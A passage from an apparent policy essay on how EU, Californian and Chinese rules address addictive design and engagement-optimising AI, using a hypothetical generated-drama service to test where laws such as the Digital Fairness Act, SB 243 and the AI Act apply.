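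The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, went further and called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. It also wanted the law to presume that a design is unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. That presumption would cover a generator that watches Dana's face and skips the natural break between episodes. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an EDRi adviser criticises the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users. The same article cites the Commission's estimate, from its impact assessment, that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost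 time.

The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The KIDS Act lists the services it covers, including video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions and general chatbots. A service that only generates its own dramas does not clearly fit any of these. It might count as a game if a child could act in the story, or as a companion if a character could talk with the child.

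California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in effect since January 2026, draws a similar boundary. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and it exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game. It would not cover a detective Dana only watches, but it might cover one who asks about her day. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

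The December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like AI came closer to regulating an objective by barring providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. But it applied only to systems that imitate a person and interact with users emotionally, so it would not have covered an ordinary generated drama either.

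Disclosure rules are also limited. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with AI and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, but 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* reports that lawmakers agreed to some delay for the duties on generated content. Under these rules, Dana would learn that a machine made her episode, but not what objective it was optimizing for. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, but this again would probably not cover her private drama.

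Anderson and colleagues want providers to state what each mode optimises for and to publish comparable test results after every update. For a drama service, a useful statement would give the weights on watch time and later ratings, and list the viewer reactions the generator has access to during viewing. An auditor would have to check the statement against the training code, because a company can change a weight without altering anything a viewer would notice.
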